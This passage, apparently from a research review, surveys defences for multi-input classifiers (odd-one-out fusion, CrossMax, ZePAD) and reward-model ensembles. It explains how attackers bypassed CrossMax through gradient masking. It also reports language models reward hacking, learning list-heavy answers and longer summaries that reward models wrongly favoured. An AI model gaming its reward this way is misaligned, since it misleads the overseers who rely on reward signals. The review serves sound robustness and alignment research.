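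A further test supports the idea that the defense works by identifying the attacked input. When the researchers used a random odd-one-out network, accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens returned to 0.0% under all three attacks. The trained network identified the attacked input 73% to 89% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The researchers also tried comparing the outputs of classifiers that each used one input, instead of their features. Under attack, this version classified only 13.1% to 16.7% of actions correctly. This result is relevant to AASIST3 because a penalty on branches that contradict one another compares only their outputs. Features seem to carry more information about which branch is wrong.

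### Why redundant inputs helped

The defence worked even better on KITTI, a dataset for self-driving cars. The three inputs were a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras. The figures are average precision scores for detecting cars, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Unaltered | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
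| Concatenation | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Gating, trained on attacked inputs | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Told which input to ignore | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The defence raised scores under attack from 5–11 to 71–77 for pedestrians and from 7–12 to 82–86 for cyclists. On unaltered data, it lowered scores by about 3 points for cars and about 2 for pedestrians and cyclists.

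The researchers attribute the difference between the two datasets to redundancy. All three KITTI inputs show where the same objects are, and two of them measure the same distances. If one depth map shows a car ten metres ahead and the other shows an empty road, the camera image can show which is wrong. The odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time. In a kitchen video, the sound of running water reveals little about what the hands are doing, so a mismatch between sound and picture doesn't necessarily mean an attack. The network wrongly flagged about a third of unaltered kitchen videos, compared with 4% of unaltered KITTI examples.

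A system also loses less by ignoring an input when its other inputs carry much of the same information. The KITTI system scored 90.4 for cars without the camera image, 3 points below the full undefended network. On kitchen actions, accuracy fell to 21.9% without the picture, more than 8 points below the full undefended network for that task.

Viakhirev and colleagues want AASIST3's branches to specialise in different fakes and also check one another. These goals are hard to combine because a branch can check another only if both have evidence about the same fake, and branches share less of that evidence as they specialise.

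The third task was to judge from text, video and sound whether a film reviewer was positive or negative. The odd-one-out network contributed less here. The full defence scored between 66% and 73% under attack, compared with 40% to 57% for concatenation. But a version with a random odd-one-out network scored between 62% and 74%, and did slightly better than the trained one when the sound was attacked. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from training the fusion layers on attacked inputs, and little came from identifying which input was attacked.

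The method assumes that two of the three inputs are untouched, and the researchers leave attacks on several inputs at once to future work. Even attacking one KITTI input alone may be unrealistic, since a change to the scene that affects the camera image could also affect the depth map estimated from cameras. AASIST3 has only one input, so an odd-one-out network would have no clean branches for comparison, though it might still learn to recognise the most damaged branch.

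The attacks were adaptive because the attacker had full access to the defended network, but they ran for only ten steps. The defence had also been trained on attacks of the same kind. A longer search might find inputs that fool both the classifier and its odd-one-out network.

### CrossMax

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a fixed rule that needs no training and lets no single predictor dominate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had the same concern as Viakhirev and colleagues, writing that averaging predictions "produces a single point of failure" because an attacker can concentrate on one network until its score outweighs all the others.

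They used the rule, called CrossMax, in an image classifier that receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They also attached a small classifier to each of the network's internal layers and combined their predictions. These classifiers therefore share one input and many of their weights, as AASIST3's branches do, although the layers run in sequence rather than in parallel.

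Merging layers made sense because attacks did not seem to spread between them. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered images to fool the final layer, most earlier layers still recognised the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise mainly affected layers at a similar depth. This suggests that some predictors can survive an attack even when they share an input, though each attack targeted only one layer.

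CrossMax has three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract its highest score, so that its favourite class gets 0.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives to that class.
3. Take the median score for each class, or the third-highest when merging layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

The idea comes from a type of auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by exaggerating. Here is an example with three predictors and a picture of a dog, where an attack has made predictor C very confident that it shows a cat:

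| | Dog | Cat | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B, original scores | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C, original scores | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Mean of original scores | 2.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| A, after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| B, after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C, after steps 1 and 2 | −12 | 0 | −10 |
| CrossMax result (median) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The mean gives "cat" and CrossMax gives "dog". Raising C's score for "cat" from 12 to 100 would not change the CrossMax result.

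A plain median of the original scores would also choose "dog" here. But in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's test with ten separately trained image classifiers, the plain median had a robust accuracy of 4% and CrossMax had 22% under an attack that could change each pixel value by 4/255. Using only one of CrossMax's two subtractions, or reversing their order, gave 4% or less.

The full system merged three of these multi-layer classifiers. Without adversarial training, it had robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. The best defences on a public leaderboard, which used adversarial training, scored 73.7% and 42.7%.

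### The re-evaluation of CrossMax

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the published code and attacked it again. They tested a single multi-layer classifier because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their strongest systems. The table shows its percentage accuracy on 100 images from each dataset as the attack becomes stronger.

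| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, computed with a mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradient also averaged over the random changes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Combining this attack with a second one of similar strength lowered robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10, from an initial 62%, and to 13.6% on CIFAR-100, from an initial 48%. The attacks used only techniques that were already known.

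The original tests had failed because of gradient masking. The classifier makes new random changes to the image every time, so the attacker computes a gradient with a different direction each time. CrossMax adds to the problem because its result depends on only a few of the scores. In the example above, the final score for "dog" stays at exactly 0 under small changes, so its gradient is zero. The final score for "cat" depends only on predictor B. An attacker who follows these gradients learns nothing about A or C, and which scores matter can change abruptly as the image changes.

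To get around this, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a mean while computing the attack, which gave them a gradient that covered every layer. They then submitted the altered images to the real classifier, with CrossMax in place. Tramèr and colleagues had defeated EMPIR's majority vote in much the same way. The success of Zhang's images also undermines the idea that most layers survive an attack. CrossMax can only choose a wrong class if several layers support it, so one attack on all the layers must have fooled many of them.

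Zhang and colleagues also show how the designers could have noticed the problem. One existing test retrains the classifier's final layer so that every image has a misclassified neighbour within the attack limit. An adequate attack should then always succeed, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had concluded from their own checks that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients. They were also reassured that attacks on their classifier produced recognisable images of the target class, but Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier can have this property and still be easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with ten separate classifiers, so gradient masking may also explain some of CrossMax's lead over the plain median in that setting.

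The first version of the re-evaluation, by four of the seven researchers, had a serious bug that made the changes to the images ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the bug, and all the figures above come from the corrected version. The researchers now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

### Trusting the more confident branch

Lei, Yang and Zhang's image classifier, ZePAD (*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, 2026), gives a branch more weight when its confidence is high, whether or not the other branches agree. This is nearly the opposite of what Viakhirev and colleagues recommend.

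ZePAD has a robust branch made of two publicly available encoders, which Lei and colleagues trained further on attacked images, and a clean branch with one encoder trained only on unaltered images. Each encoder has its own classifier. If its highest class probability is $m$, its confidence is

$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)},$$

and its weight is its share of the total confidence. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 lead to weights of 70%, 19% and 12%.

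The reasoning is that a network is most confident about inputs that resemble its training data, so the clean branch should be more confident on ordinary images and the robust branch on attacked ones. Lei and colleagues observed this pattern in their tests. They also used it to detect attacks, flagging an image whenever the robust branch was more confident than the clean one by at least 0.1. The check's accuracy ranged from 63.9% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, to 82.5% on CIFAR-10.

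The weighting helped only slightly. Averaged over five encoders, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.7% with the weighting and 75.8% with a plain average of the outputs. A rule based on the entropy of each output scored only 25.8%, so the choice of confidence measure matters a great deal. In a test on photographs of animals, the robust branch alone scored 72.5% under attack and the full system scored 74.7%. Most of ZePAD's robustness came from adversarial training, as in many of the ensembles described earlier. The clean branch helped mainly on unaltered images, where it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.7%.

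An attacker who knows the rule could exploit it by making one branch confidently wrong. Suppose there are two classes, and two of the three branches give the correct class a probability of 80%, while an attack makes the third give the wrong class 99%. A plain average gives the correct class 54%, so the classifier is right. ZePAD gives the attacked branch 52% of the weight, so the wrong class wins with 61%.

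Lei and colleagues did not test such an attack. Their attacks apply one fixed change to all images, computed from public encoders without knowledge of the final task. Even in what they call the white-box setting, the attacker knows the encoders chosen for the robust branch but not the one in the clean branch, and does not target the merged decision. Low confidence may be a useful sign of this kind of attack. But an attack that maximises the classifier's loss tends to produce confident mistakes, so rewarding confidence would help the attacker.

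### Penalties for disagreement between reward models

Disagreement penalties have had a longer test in language models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This resembles an attack, because training can discover answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, therefore scored each answer with five reward models and used the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance:

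$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

If four models give an answer 2 points and one gives it 7, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4. With $\lambda=0.5$, the final score is 1, so an answer that all five rate at 2 now beats it. If all five wrongly give an answer 7 points, the variance is zero and there is no penalty.

Coste and colleagues first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. They judged the chosen answers with a larger reward model that stood in for human preferences. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, selecting by the plain mean eventually led to worse answers, but selecting by the penalised score did not. When they used the penalised score to train the language model, they also needed a small penalty for departing from the original model to prevent this decline completely.

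In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, and the plain mean usually did about as well as any other way of combining the members' scores. Ensembles beat single reward models, especially if the members had been pretrained separately, but they did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that all members shared. One assistant learned to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. A summariser doubled the length of its summaries. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement between them.

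Later work supports this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the combined judgement of several evaluators, without a penalty for disagreement. Its accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased reward models brings the result closer to the ideal one, but that if the models share a bias, the result converges on what the biased reward favours.

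Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the penalty with a plain mean on 120 maths problems, using five evaluators to choose among 32 answers per problem. The chosen answer was correct for 10.8% of the problems with the penalty and 10.0% with the mean, a difference well within the margin of error.

They also prove that no rule based only on the evaluators' scores can detect an error that all of them share. Suppose three evaluators score an answer 5, 6 and 7. If the answer's true quality is 6, they are right on average, and if it is 2, they all overrate it. The scores, and therefore the disagreement between them, are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a check of whether the answer is correct, or an assumption about how the evaluators err.
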